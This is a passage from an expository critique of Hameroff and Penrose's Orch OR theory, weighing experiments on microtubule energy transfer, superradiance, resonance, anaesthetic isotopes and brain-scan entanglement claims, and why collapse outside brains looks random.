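Experiments with light come closer to testing for quantum effects. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and can pass the energy to another tryptophan nearby. *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules* describes an experiment that added a dye to drain this energy from microtubules in a test tube, and used the fluorescence to work out how far the energy travels. It travelled 6.6 nanometres, or 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Ma and Wang think classical hopping from molecule to molecule cannot easily explain the distance. But a tubulin is 8 nanometres long, so the energy travels less than the length of one protein, while Orch OR needs coherence across billions of them. The anaesthetics may act in an ordinary way, by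 changing how the protein screens electrical forces, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*.

The same paper cites a computer model in which the effects of anaesthetics on tubulin match their potency. However, researchers have long known that more potent anaesthetics tend to dissolve better in oil, and tubulin has oily pockets. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb found a similar match for a firefly enzyme that has nothing to do with consciousness.

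Another experiment found signs of superradiance, in which many molecules share one excitation and emit light together faster than they would separately. Ma and Wang describe networks of tens of thousands of tryptophans that behave this way. This is a quantum effect, and *The Quantum Measurement Problem* calls it surprising that coherence can survive for the nanoseconds that fluorescence takes. But a nanosecond is 25 million times shorter than 25 milliseconds, and a shared excitation displaces almost no mass, so gravity would not be expected to collapse it.

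Hameroff and Penrose put more weight on the finding by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan that single microtubules conduct alternating current unusually well at certain frequencies, such as 8.9 million cycles a second. They treat a resonance at 10,000 cycles a second as evidence of coherence lasting 10⁻⁴ seconds. But a resonance only shows that something vibrates at that rate, and ordinary objects such as guitar strings resonate without quantum coherence.

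Other researchers have looked for quantum effects outside microtubules. Forms of xenon with different nuclear spins differ in strength as anaesthetics, which suggests that nuclear spin can influence the chemistry of the brain. A similar experiment with two forms of calcium in mice found no difference. Christian Kerskens and his colleagues reported heartbeat-linked signals in brain scans of awake people and interpreted them as signs of entanglement. Critics suspect the signals are ordinary effects of blood flow, and Ma and Wang know of no independent replication.

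Schrödinger evolution (U) explains spin chemistry, energy transfer and superradiance without any change to quantum theory, so finding these effects in the brain would not be evidence for objective reduction, let alone for a non-computable choice.

### Why other collapses look random

Collapses would also happen constantly outside brains. Physicists have recorded vast numbers of measurement results that fit the Born rule, with no sign of anything but chance. If collapse follows a non-computable law, one would expect some trace of it in laboratory results.

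Hameroff and Penrose answer that the surroundings hide any non-random influence on which alternative survives. If a water droplet is in two places at once, the air around it soon becomes part of the superposition and may contribute most of the E_G. The random arrangement of the air then affects the result, and any non-random influence would be "completely masked by this randomness". Only a superposition that stayed isolated until it collapsed at time τ could reveal that influence.

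The reply is consistent, but Penrose still has to explain why the hidden law and the random surroundings always combine to give exactly the Born rule's probabilities. The same reply could also be used to excuse the lack of evidence for almost any law of collapse, computable or not.

Whether brains could use collapse for anything non-computable also depends on the dispute over decoherence. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that protection from the surroundings evolved gradually, because quantum computing in microtubules could have been useful to simpler organisms before any superposition lasted until τ, when gravity would collapse it. But if ions and water in the human brain still disturb superpositions before τ, then on their own account collapses in microtubules are as random as those in a laboratory detector. By the 1956 theorem on machines that toss coins, such random collapses would not help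 the brain do anything non-computable.
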